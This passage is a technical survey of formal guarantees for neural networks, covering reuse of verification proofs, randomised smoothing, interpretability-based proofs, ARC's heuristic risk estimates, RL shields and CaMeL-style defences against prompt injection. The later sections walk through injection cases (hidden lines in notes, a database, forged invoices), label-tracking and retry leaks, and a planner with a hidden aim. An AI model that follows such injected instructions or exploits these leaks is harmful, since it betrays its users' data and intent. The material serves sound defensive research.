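The final list of cases covers every possible input for any network with the same units in the same arrangement, whatever its weights, so the verifier can start from that list instead of the undivided problem. In the paper's example, this reduces the number of bounding calculations from nine to five. IVAN also removes splits that did little to improve the bounds, which reduces the number to three. If the bounds for an old case are too loose for the new network, IVAN splits that case further. A large change in the weights can therefore make verification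 slower, but it can't lead to a wrong proof.

IVAN was on average 2.4 times as fast as the ordinary method on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, and 3.8 times as fast on the ACAS Xu networks. It cut the time for one query about a quantised MNIST network from 75.5 to 1.7 seconds. The speed-ups for the five image classifiers were larger with 16-bit integers (1.87 to 4.43 times) than with 8-bit integers (1.25 to 2.02 times).

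The researchers also changed every weight at random. With changes of 2 per cent, IVAN was faster than verifying from scratch on all five classifiers, but with changes of 10 per cent it was slower on four of them. According to the paper, even the 2 per cent changes alter a network more than quantisation, pruning or fine-tuning usually does. Reuse should therefore help with many fine-tuned networks, although the reported averages come from quantised ones.

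The old proof can cover the new network without another run of the verifier if the changes are small and confined to the last layer. Suppose the specification requires a score of at least 0, the old proof shows that the score is at least 2, and the vector of values entering the last layer never has a length above 40. If δ is the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes, the score can move by at most 40δ, so it stays at or above 0 for any change with δ up to 0.05.

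Apart from such cases, FANC and IVAN use the old proof only to produce a new one faster for the altered network, not to show that the old one still holds. If compression has made the network unsafe at some image, reusing the old proof won't produce a new one there. Even a new proof may not cover the installed network, because proofs made in exact arithmetic can fail for the rounded arithmetic of deployed hardware, as Szász and colleagues showed.

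### When templates don't help

Templates save time only if many queries reach the middle layer with similar ranges. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) examines when this happens. Its experiments shared templates between queries about the same unaltered network, so they don't measure the effect of compression. But a template that covers few queries on the original network is unlikely to cover many on a compressed copy.

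In their explanation, a ReLU unit is stable in a query if its input is never negative or never positive, so that the unit behaves like a linear function. If the input can have either sign, the unit is unstable, and the verifier has to use looser bounds. A template that covers several queries has to include all their ranges, so a unit that is unstable in any of the queries is also unstable in the template.

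Suppose a layer has 200 units and each query makes 10 of them unstable. A template for all the queries can have as few as 10 unstable units if they are the same 10 each time, but if they differ from query to query, it may have to treat all 200 as unstable, and its bounds will probably be too loose to prove anything. Das and colleagues measure this overlap with jointly stable neurons, the share of a layer's units that are stable in at least a given fraction of the queries. If 150 of the 200 units are stable in at least 90 per cent of the queries, the share at that level is 75 per cent.

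The researchers measured this on twelve networks, six for MNIST and six for CIFAR-10, each with seven layers of 200 units. The six networks for each dataset were trained differently: one with ordinary training for accuracy, one on deliberately misleading pictures (adversarial training), and four with certified training. For 100 pictures per network, the researchers generated queries with random pixel changes, altered patches and, for MNIST, combinations of rotation, contrast and brightness.

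Layers with more jointly stable units usually had templates that covered more queries. Coverage was generally higher in later layers and in networks with certified training. At the second layer of the MNIST networks, coverage was about 80 per cent with one certified training method and less than 60 per cent with another. But joint stability isn't sufficient. In the early layers of the CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary or adversarial training, many units were jointly stable, but their ranges differed too much between queries for a template to contain them.

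The best layer for a template depends on both how many queries the template covers there and how much work each match saves. In a seven-layer network, a template after the second layer that covers 80 per cent of the queries saves 0.8 × 5/7, or about 57 per cent, of the work. One after the sixth layer saves only a seventh, even if it covers every query. Making templates and comparing queries with them also takes time, so templates that cover too few queries make verification slower.

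Das and colleagues built a tool, FastCert, that tries out templates on 200 sample queries per picture, then chooses the layers and the number of templates, or uses none. They compared it with a fixed policy from earlier work, which always places one template at the second layer and one at the third. They tested both on proving robustness against changes to any three pixels, using two published methods that combine many choices of pixels into one query. For example, a proof that the label survives any change to a set of 100 pixels also covers all 161,700 groups of three within that set. They ran 750,000 queries for each network, from ten pictures.

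The table shows results for one of the two methods, using the more precise of two ways to calculate bounds. Coverage is the share of queries that a template settled, and speed is relative to the same verifier without templates.

| Training | Pictures | Coverage, fixed policy | Speed, fixed policy | Coverage, FastCert | Speed, FastCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified, against altered patches | MNIST | 87.0% | 1.91 | 98.6% | 2.10 |
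| Certified, against altered patches | CIFAR-10 | 46.3% | 1.31 | 68.4% | 1.45 |
| Certified, against several kinds of change | MNIST | 43.7% | 1.12 | 85.3% | 1.24 |
| Certified, against several kinds of change | CIFAR-10 | 3.5% | 0.94 | 31.5% | 1.02 |
| Adversarial | MNIST | 0.5% | 0.91 | 88.7% | 1.17 |
| Adversarial | CIFAR-10 | 0.0% | 0.92 | 10.2% | 1.05 |
| Ordinary | MNIST | 56.0% | 1.21 | 90.2% | 1.34 |
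| Ordinary | CIFAR-10 | 0.0% | 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.99 |

Of the three networks trained against altered patches, the table shows the one on which templates helped most. The networks in the table also differ in size, so training doesn't explain all the variation. The results also depend on how bounds are calculated. With plain intervals, templates settled none of the queries about the MNIST network with ordinary training.

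Across all 48 combinations of network, query method and bounding method, FastCert was on average 1.13 times as fast as the fixed policy. Its published speed-ups over a verifier that uses no templates average about 1.24, but in 22 combinations the gain was 5 per cent or less. When templates are useless, FastCert usually detects this and loses only 1 to 4 per cent in speed, while the fixed policy loses up to 14 per cent.

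### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee by turning a base classifier f into a smoothed classifier g, without calculating ranges inside the network. To label a picture x, g adds random noise to every pixel in many copies of x, runs f on each copy, and returns the label that f gives most often. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far someone can change x without changing the label that g gives it. Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most common label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The label stays the same for every change whose length is less than

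R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, on a scale where 1 is the full range from black to white. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, a normally distributed quantity is less than 1.28 standard deviations above its average with probability 0.9, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28.

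With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the formula gives R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. Someone could change one colour value by 163 of its 255 steps, or a hundred values by 16 steps each, and g would still return the same label. Halving σ while keeping the probabilities the same reduces R to 0.32. In practice f usually makes fewer mistakes with less noise, which raises p_A, but p_A would have to reach about 0.995 to bring R back to 0.64.

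The proof uses the worst classifier consistent with the known probabilities. With two labels, this classifier divides all possible pictures with a flat boundary at right angles to the direction of the change. In the example, 90 per cent of the noisy copies of x lie on the correct side, so x is 1.28 standard deviations from the boundary. Because σ is 0.5, a change of length 0.64 is also 1.28 standard deviations, so it moves the picture to the boundary, where only half of the noisy copies get the correct label. Any smaller change leaves the correct label in the majority. The theorem can't give a larger radius from the same information, because for any longer change, some classifier with these probabilities would change its label.

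The theorem assumes nothing about f, which can be a network of any size and design or even a random procedure. It therefore still holds after quantisation, pruning, fine-tuning or the replacement of the whole network. Engineers can also sample f on the hardware that will run it, which helps with rounding errors. However, a computer can only approximate the normally distributed noise that the theorem assumes.

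The certificate for a particular picture doesn't survive in the same way, because p_A and p_B depend on f. Nobody can calculate them exactly for a large network, so engineers run f on many noisy copies of the picture and use statistics to find a lower bound on p_A and an upper bound on p_B. The resulting guarantee has a small, chosen probability of being wrong. The number of copies also limits the radius. If all 1,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on p_A at 99.9 per cent confidence is 0.993, so with σ = 0.5 the certified radius can't exceed 1.23.

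After a change to f, engineers have to run the new network on noisy copies of each picture and estimate the probabilities again. They have to do the same if they change σ. This can take hours for a single network and 500 test pictures, according to Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*. Their method transfers part of the old certificate. It estimates an upper bound ζ on the probability that the old and new networks give a noisy copy different labels. In the worst case, every disagreement takes a vote from the leading label and gives it to the runner-up, so the new radius is

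R′ = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(p_B + ζ)).

In the example, ζ = 0.01 reduces the radius from 0.64 to about 0.61. The average ζ was between 0.006 and 0.010 for two large networks with 8-bit weights or with the smallest 10 per cent of their weights removed. The certificate does not transfer if p_A − ζ is one half or less, as when p_A = 0.505 and ζ = 0.01.

The method saves time because a probability close to 0 takes fewer samples to estimate than one near one half. Estimating a probability to within half a percentage point at 99 per cent confidence takes about 41,500 samples if the true value is 0.05 and 216,900 if it is 0.5. Ugare and colleagues also reuse the noise from the first certification, so they only have to run the new network and compare its labels with the stored ones. If p_A is already close to 1, their tool estimates it directly for the new network, because using ζ then has no advantage.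 Certification was up to 4.1 times as fast as certifying the new network from scratch. Each of the two estimates could be wrong, and their chances of error add up.

Smoothing makes a classifier considerably less useful. Each answer requires many runs of the network, and more noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the picture. Cohen and colleagues measured the effect of noise on accuracy in 2019 using ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier labelled 67 per cent of the pictures correctly, and 49 per cent were both correctly labelled and certified for changes of length 0.5. With σ = 1, ordinary accuracy fell to 44 per cent, and only 12 per cent of the pictures were both correctly labelled and certified for changes of length 3.

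## Proofs about small transformers of different sizes

The network verifiers described so far treat a network as a formula and use no knowledge of how it solves its task. Tegmark and Omohundro hope that interpretability research will help make AI provably safe. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used interpretability to write proofs about very small transformers trained to output the largest of K numbers. They worked out each network's method, then used it to prove that the network answers at least a certain share of all possible inputs correctly.

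### How the networks find the largest number

A transformer processes a list of items, which here are whole numbers from 0 to 63. In a step called attention, it gives each item a score, converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and averages the items' contributions, weighted by those shares. If one item scores s points higher than another, its share is e^s times as large. The networks in this experiment have one attention step and about 8,300 parameters. Language models have many such steps, with layers of simpler units between them, and billions of parameters.

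The networks all learned much the same method. The attention score rises by about 1.24 for each increase of one in a number's value, so a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. In the list 10, 12, 7, 11, the 12 gets about 73 per cent of the attention, the 11 gets 21 per cent, the 10 gets 6 per cent and the 7 gets less than 1 per cent. Each number raises the score of the matching answer in proportion to its share of attention, and the network returns the answer with the highest score, which here is 12. The order of the list has little effect, as does a direct connection that carries the last number past the attention step.

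### From checking every input to a shorter proof

With K = 4 there are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. Running the network on all of them and counting the correct answers proves its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92 per cent. But this takes about 2^47 operations (140 trillion), and each additional number in the list multiplies the work by more than 64. For K = 20 it would take about 2^148 operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is 2^70 times the computation used to train the language model GPT-3.

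The first shortcut uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. Replacing the smaller numbers in a list with copies of the most harmful one can only make the result worse, so the proof only needs to check lists made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other. For example, the network must get 12, 40, 7, 30 right if it gets simpler lists such as 12, 40, 12, 30 and 7, 40, 7, 30 right. There are at most 262,144 (64^3) such combinations of three numbers, and the proof assumes the worst order for each. It takes about 34 million (2^25) operations and establishes an average accuracy of at least 95.3 per cent. The bound is below the true accuracy because when one combination fails, the proof counts every list that depends on it as wrong.

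An even shorter proof considers only the largest and last numbers in each list. It uses a single worst case for all the numbers far enough below the largest, and counts a list as wrong if its second-largest number is closer than that. This takes about 2^21 (2 million) operations and proves an accuracy of at least 70.2 per cent.

The bound would be only half as high, at 34.9 per cent, without a trick that reduces the dependency problem seen in the two-unit network. When two terms of a sum depend on the same number, Gross and colleagues move the average of one term into the other before they minimise each separately.

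The most compact proofs also use a pattern the researchers found in the attention scores. These scores form a table with one row for each possible last number and one column for each number that might receive attention. Almost all the variation in the table follows this pattern, in which larger numbers receive higher scores whatever the last number is. It is about 620 times as strong as the next pattern. A proof can use the pattern instead of the full table if it also bounds the error. Treating both the table and the direct connection this way gives a bound of 61.0 per cent. The bound falls to 28.3 per cent if the proof also bounds the error in the attention scores without multiplying together any of the matrices that produce them.

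These last two steps reduce the computation needed for parts of the proof, but the total stays at about 2^21 operations for networks of this size. Most of the remaining work is checking that each number raises the score of the right answer, and Gross and colleagues found no good shortcut for that.

### Other training runs and longer lists

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies: the exhaustive one, the one with three numbers, and 100 variants of the shorter ones. They applied them to 151 networks with K = 4, which differed only in the random numbers used in training, and to 604 more with K = 5, 10 or 20. The table shows the average accuracy proved for lists of numbers from 0 to 63.

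| Strategy | Operations, K = 4 | Operations, K = 20 | K = 4 | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2^47 | 2^148 | 99.9% | Too long | Too long | Too long |
| Three numbers | 2^25 | 2^29 | 95.3% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 88.4% |
| Two numbers | 2^21 | 2^24 | 70.2% | 70.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |
| Two numbers, simple patterns | 2^21 | 2^24 | 61.0% | 62.8% | 62.5% | 52.6% |
| The same, without multiplying the attention matrices | 2^21 | 2^24 | 28.3% | 33.5% | 39.0% | 32.1% |

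The strategy with three numbers carried over best. Its bounds had a standard deviation of only 0.9 percentage points across the training runs with K = 4, and it took less than two minutes even with K = 20. Doubling the range of numbers to 128 lowered its bound for K = 10 from 91.4 to 88.2 per cent. Some variants proved almost nothing at any size. For example, some bounded the direct connection with a standard tool from linear algebra instead of a method designed for this purpose, and their average bound never exceeded about 0.01 per cent.

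Random samples showed that the larger networks, with K = 20, were still about 99.5 per cent accurate, so most of the fall in the bounds comes from the proofs. If a specification required 90 per cent accuracy, the strategy with three numbers would prove that the average network with K = 10 met it, but could not prove this for the average network with K = 20.

The proof strategy carries over between networks, but the finished proof does not. Each proof has two parts. One is a theorem, which people prove once, that a certain program never returns more than the true accuracy of any network of this design. The other is the record of running that program on one network's weights, which someone has to do again after retraining. The theorem covers every training run and every K, so a bad match between strategy and network can make the bound useless but never false. Adding a second attention step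 would require a new theorem.

Gross and colleagues analysed the networks without altering them, so the networks lost no accuracy. But they assumed exact arithmetic and left rounding errors to future work. A 95 per cent accuracy bound also permits errors on up to 5 per cent of lists, which would be far too many if an error could be catastrophic.

### Why small errors add up

Any description of how a network works leaves out part of what it does. In these networks, the omitted part looks like random noise, and a proof has to allow for the worst way the resulting errors could combine.

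Gross and colleagues measured the effect in one network with K = 4. The network's attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. After removing the main patterns from each matrix, the researchers asked how much the remainder could change the difference between two scores in the same row of the table.

| Method | Largest possible change |
|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices and look at every entry | 1.85 |
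| Multiply them and use the most the product can stretch any vector | 10.7 |
| Find the most that each matrix can stretch a vector, then multiply the four figures | 43 |
| Bound the differences within rows, one matrix at a time | 97 |
| Use the square root of the sum of each matrix's squared entries | 2,732 |

On the same scale, raising a number by 1 raises its score by about 7, so the true error is too small to give a smaller number a higher score than a larger one. With a bound of 97, however, a proof can show that the largest number gets the most attention only if every smaller number is at least 14 below it. Only about 40 per cent of four-number lists meet this condition. The last strategy in the previous table uses this bound, which helps explain why it proves so little. With a bound of 2,732, no list would have a large enough gap.

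The problem gets worse with depth because each layer can magnify the errors it receives. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) writes the worst case as

e_l ≤ M_l · e_(l−1) + δ_l,

where e_l is the error after layer l, M_l is the most the layer can magnify a difference, and δ_l is the new error it adds. If every layer adds 0.01 and can triple what it receives, the bound is about 295 after 10 layers and more than 17 million after 20. The real errors may largely cancel out, but a proof can use this only if someone can show why they do. Gross and colleagues suspect that often there is no short explanation.

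### Other tasks and larger models

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to transformers with a layer of 512 ReLU units. The networks add two numbers and return the remainder after division by 59. Yip and colleagues found that the units work like the thin rectangles used to approximate the area under a curve. They used this to bound the layer's error without running the layer on every input. For four components of one network, they proved upper bounds of 0.48 to 0.70 on the relative error, while the true errors were 0.03 to 0.05. The bounds are loose, but any value below 1 shows that the explanation accounts for part of what the layer does. Of 151 training runs, 100 produced networks whose units all followed the expected pattern.

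Another experiment shows that a proof strategy can work on one network and fail on another of exactly the same design. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Their verifier builds an idealised network that follows the supposed method exactly, checks it with a single run, and then bounds how far the real network can differ from it. This took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every input. The resulting lower bound on accuracy was close to 100 per cent for about half the networks and 0 for the others, although exhaustive checking showed that they were all about equally accurate. Inspection showed that many of the networks with a bound of 0 had learned something different from the supposed method.

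Researchers wrote all these strategies by hand for particular tasks. *Interactions between crosscoder features* outlines a way to automate this work using a crosscoder, a second network trained to represent the activity in all of a model's layers as a combination of a limited number of features. One general theorem could then turn any crosscoder into a proof about its model. On a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the method's errors were too large to give a useful bound on the whole model, but it did give bounds within single layers.

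Much of the error arises when several features affect the same unit. The researchers therefore trained crosscoders so that one feature would dominate each unit. In one layer, keeping only the dominant feature for each unit preserved 63 per cent of the performance that the full crosscoder recovered, compared with 10 per cent for an ordinary crosscoder. This makes the explanation simpler, but the researchers say the method is not yet practical for large models.

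### Heuristic estimates instead of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens. This is the approach of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit organisation that funded their work. Suppose a network's output contains 10,000 small errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01. Without more information about the errors, a proof has to allow for a total of 100. If the signs are unrelated, the total will typically be about 1. A heuristic argument treats quantities as unrelated unless someone has found a reason to think otherwise, so it gives an estimate of about 1.

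The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* illustrates how this differs from testing by estimating the share of numbers up to 2^30 that have an even number of prime factors, counting repeated factors separately. Among the first eight numbers, only 1, 4 and 6 do, so treating these eight as a sample gives an estimate of 37.5 per cent. The heuristic method starts by assuming that about half of all numbers have the property and that knowing whether one number has it doesn't help predict whether another does. The eight known cases therefore change the estimate only for those eight numbers, and the overall estimate stays within a ten-millionth of a percentage point of 50 per cent. The true share is also close to half.

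ARC wants to use such methods to estimate the probability that an AI system will do something catastrophic. Testing can easily miss an event that happens once in a billion uses, but analysing the network's weights might show how likely it is without producing an example. ARC would then train the system to lower the estimate. The plan depends on a conjecture that the talk *Low probability estimation* calls the "matching sampling principle". According to this conjecture, whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, a method that analyses the underlying structure can do at least as well.

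The newest evidence comes from *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), which estimates the average output of simple networks with random weights over all inputs from a normal distribution. The algorithm calculates the average of each unit in the first layer and how the units vary together, then uses these figures to calculate the same statistics for the next layer, and so on, without ever running the network on an input. More detailed versions also track how far the values depart from a normal distribution.

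For a fixed number of layers and small enough errors, the algorithm provably reaches a given average accuracy with less computation than sampling, by a factor proportional to the width of the network. The theorem covers units that compute polynomials, but the experiments used ReLU. In networks with 256 units per layer and two hidden layers, the best versions of the algorithm had about a thousandth of the squared error of sampling for the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, they had between a hundredth and a tenth. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

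The algorithm did especially well on rare events. For events with a probability of about one in 570,000, its typical error was less than 30 per cent when it used about as much computation as 5,695 samples require. That many samples would usually contain no such event.

The heuristic estimate improves as a random network gets wider, because more small errors cancel out. A worst-case bound can't benefit from this cancellation, and depth is a problem for both approaches.

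ARC gives up soundness. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues proved a theorem about the average error over many random networks, which doesn't limit the error for any one of them. Randomised smoothing can also be wrong, but its users choose the probability of that in advance. A heuristic estimate of one in a million comes with no stated probability of being wrong and no certificate for a verifier to check. If the 10,000 errors in the earlier example all turn out to be positive, they add up to 100, and nothing in the estimate would show this.

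Training makes such exceptions more likely because it adjusts the weights together to produce particular behaviour. The algorithm has no good guarantees for trained networks, and ARC acknowledges that such estimates can perform terribly. ARC hopes to record structure as training creates it and correct the estimate to match, but says it lacks "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand". It also wants to watch training, not just analyse the finished weights, because someone could deliberately disguise what a network does. After a design change, engineers could rerun the estimator, as they can a proof strategy. But if the method doesn't fit the new network, a proof strategy gives a low bound, whereas an estimator may underestimate the risk.

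## Safety guarantees placed around a model that may be replaced

A gatekeeper, as in ARIA's original plan, is a component that blocks a model's actions. The safety proof covers only the gatekeeper, so developers can replace the model without a new proof. However, the proof depends on how well the gatekeeper's designers have described everything else.

### Shields for learning agents

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, so it may try dangerous ones while learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a shield, a program that blocks unsafe actions during and after learning.

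The shield is computed in advance from a specification and a simplified world model. The computation treats the future as a game in which the learner chooses actions and the environment chooses what happens next, within the limits of the world model. It starts with all the states that meet the specification and repeatedly removes every state from which no action is guaranteed to keep the learner in the set, until there are no more such states. The learner can stay safe forever from any remaining state, and the shield blocks exactly those actions that might lead out of the set.

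Suppose a tank can hold 10 units of water and must never overflow. In each step, the learner can open a valve, which adds up to 2 units, or keep it closed. The shield allows opening only at level 8 or below, because 8 + 2 = 10. If the valve has to stay open for two steps at a time, the limit falls to 6. Opening it at 7 could raise the water to 9 in the first step, which is safe, but to 11 in the second. Alshiekh and colleagues use a 100-litre tank with an inflow of up to 2 litres per second and a valve that must keep each setting for three seconds. Their shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres.

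This calculation doesn't depend on how the learner works, so engineers can retrain or replace it and the tank still won't overflow. Alshiekh and colleagues tried two learning algorithms on their tank, and both found the best policy sooner with a shield.

If a new pump adds 3 units per step, however, the old shield still allows opening at level 8, and the water can reach 11. Engineers then have to compute a new shield with a limit of 7. Alternatively, they could prove once that opening is safe whenever the level plus the most the pump can add is at most 10. They would then only have to update the pump's maximum for each new pump. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) develops shields from general proofs of this kind.

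A wrong world model can also disable the shield. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, if the shield observes something that the world model excludes, it enters a state where it allows every action, because the theorem does not cover such environments. A real system would need a fallback for this case.

In experiments with a robot on a grid, a simulated car, the video game Seaquest and the tank, shielded learners did at least as well as unshielded ones. The car without a shield was still crashing at the end of training. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that a shield never blocks more than its world model makes necessary, but a cautious world model requires more blocking. Even if the valve in the small tank adds no more than 1 unit, the shield still forbids opening it at level 9.

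### How CaMeL separates plans from data

The game for the 100-litre tank has 602 states. An AI agent that handles someone's email and bank account faces far too many states to list, and few of them are precisely defined. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* in 2025, enforces a narrower rule to defend against prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in an email, web page or file, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user.

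Suppose a user asks for a summary of some meeting notes to go to Julie, and an attacker has added a line to the notes that asks for a copy to go elsewhere. CaMeL works as follows:

1. A language model, the planner, reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a program for the whole task, which fetches the notes, has them summarised and sends the summary to Julie.
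2. An interpreter runs the program. It stores the notes in a variable, and the planner never sees them.
3. A second language model, the reader, summarises the notes. It can return text but can't use tools.
4. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. The summary inherits the labels of the notes.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against a security policy. For example, a policy can forbid sending private notes to anyone without permission to read them.

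The attacker's line may distort the summary, but it can't cause a second message, because the program sends only one. The interpreter checks each call when the program makes it, so it doesn't have to predict what the program will do, which no checker can do for every program.

### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls CaMeL's main guarantee control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent's tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted text can influence which branch of the plan runs but can't add a new branch. The guarantee doesn't require either of CaMeL's two models to recognise an attack, so it still holds if developers replace both.

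The guarantee doesn't ensure that the plan is harmless or that the data is correct. CaMeL assumes that attackers can't tamper with the planner, and a planner with a hidden aim could write a theft into the program. If the program takes an account number from an invoice, a forged invoice can redirect the payment without changing the plan. Only the security policies can stop this, by blocking payments to account numbers from untrusted sources.

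In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) describe an extreme case they found when running CaMeL without policies. The user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file, and the planner wrote a program with a branch for every tool. The file's contents determined which branch ran, so whoever controlled the file could use any tool, even though the plan never changed.

Garby and colleagues also found errors in how CaMeL's interpreter labels data. One involves a program that starts with two public variables, *a* and *b*, both true:

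- If the user's bank balance is above a threshold, set *a* to false.
- If *a* is still true, set *b* to false.
- If *b* is still true, send an email.

The interpreter marks a variable as secret only when an assignment to it runs because of a secret. With a high balance, it marks *a* but skips the second assignment, so *b* stays public and the email goes out. With a low balance, *b* becomes false and no email goes out. The presence or absence of the email therefore reveals whether the balance is high, and the policy check doesn't detect the leak. An outside attacker can't easily exploit this, because the planner never reads the attacker's text, but the policies still don't hold for every program a planner might write.

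Another leak comes from retries. When a policy blocks a program, CaMeL starts again outside the part of the system that tracks labels. Each blocked attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it.

Garby and colleagues designed a programming language, LLMbda, and wrote its interpreter in Lean so that their proofs apply to the same program that calls the model. Their main theorem covers every program in the language, including code that a model writes during a run. If the inputs to two runs differ only in their secrets, each public outcome is equally likely in both, except for the effect of runs that never finish. If at most 4 per cent of runs fail to finish in either case, the probability of any public outcome differs by at most 4 percentage points. The same theorem limits the influence of untrusted inputs on trusted results.

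The theorem makes no assumption about whether the model is capable or honest, but it does assume that each answer depends only on the conversation the model receives. It would therefore not cover a model that secretly kept a memory between conversations.

Programs in LLMbda can override the rules by marking an untrusted value as trusted. For example, a program might have a model sort an email into one of eight categories and then use the category in a reply. An attacker who controls the email can influence at most three bits of that reply. Garby and colleagues prove that these overrides can't leak secrets, but they give up some protection against manipulation.

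### How many tasks agents still complete

AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: office work, the messaging service Slack, banking and travel. It combines these tasks with hidden instructions to measure how often attacks succeed. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that, without any defence, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite completed 22.7 per cent of the ordinary tasks, the lowest share of any model tested, and GPT-5.5 completed 88.7 per cent, the highest.

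CaMeL completes considerably fewer ordinary tasks with its policies than without them. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with and without policies and compared it with Randori, an agent they wrote in LLMbda. *Kairos* (2026), which presents another defence, reports a comparison across all four settings. The table gives the share of ordinary tasks completed.

| Test | No defence | CaMeL without policies | CaMeL with policies | Newer system |
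|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garby and colleagues, banking, GPT-5.2 | – | 66.7% | 37.5% | 75.0% (Randori) |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, MiMo-v2.5 | – | 70.8% | 37.5% | 64.6% (Randori) |
| *Kairos*, all settings, one of three models | 87.0% | – | 40.4% | 84.6% (Kairos) |

There are only 16 banking tasks, so those figures have margins of error of about 19 to 27 percentage points, but the other tests show the same pattern. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks and the SecureClaw system completed 59. None of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded. Each of these comparisons comes from the developers of a rival system, who had less reason to tune CaMeL than their own system.

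The newer systems let slightly more attacks through. In the Kairos test, attacks succeeded 28.3 per cent of the time without a defence, 0.4 per cent with CaMeL and 1.3 per cent with Kairos. Randori resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill from a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking where data comes from can't distinguish a real bill from a forged one stored in the same place. Without overrides, Randori blocked the forged bill but couldn't pay a real one either.

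Much of the drop in completed tasks occurs because ordinary tasks often need untrusted data. *SPA* (2026) describes a system that also plans before it reads any data. It completed 53.0 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks without label checks and 29.0 per cent with them. The checks stopped about 53 per cent of its runs, typically because the plan passed untrusted data to a tool that accepts only trusted data. They also stopped the only four attacks that succeeded without them. All four were on the banking task for which CaMeL's planner had written a branch for every tool.

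CaMeL fails to complete some tasks because of the model it uses. Its planner has to write one valid program before seeing any data, and some models do this badly. *MetaPermit* (2026) tested CaMeL with MiniMax-M2.7 and examined 5,581 attacked runs that were secure but didn't complete the user's task. It reports that in 4,706 of them, the agent made at most two tool calls and then stopped. A better planner would probably finish more of these tasks without any change to the guarantee.

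A developer can also have the system ask a person to approve a doubtful action instead of blocking it. FIDES, from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), tracks labels as CaMeL does, but calls the planner again before each step and hides untrusted values from it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) found that an agent without labels asked for approval 1.5 to 2.6 times as often as agents with labels, for the same share of tasks completed. When a system relies on approval, its guarantee depends partly on people reading what they approve.

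### Several agents, and agents that use a screen

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when developers combine several protected agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with a coordinator, a database agent and a messaging agent, each running CaMeL without policies. They asked the system to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all job applicants, and hid an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

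The coordinator's plan never changed, but the coordinator included the summary, with its hidden instruction, in its request to the messaging agent. Because the messaging agent treats the coordinator as its user, its planner treated the instruction as trusted and added the email. As with the duplicated unit in the two-unit network, the whole system failed its specification even though every part met its own. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness exists in any such hierarchy of two or more agents if one tool returns untrusted data and agents can freely use tool results in their requests.

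The repair, multi-CaMeL, gives each request between agents one channel for instructions and another for data. The interpreter rejects instructions that depend on any tool's output, and the receiving planner can't see the data.

In tests with five models and 949 attacks per model, an average of 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. These attacks are a weak test, because GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any defence. The argument for multi-CaMeL is stronger evidence than these results, but it assumes that the interpreter tracks every dependency, and multi-CaMeL uses CaMeL's interpreter, which misses some.

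Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the loss in performance on a benchmark about managing industrial equipment. Using CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. With the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures occurred because the need for an extra step became clear only after the agent had seen some data, when the plan could no longer change.

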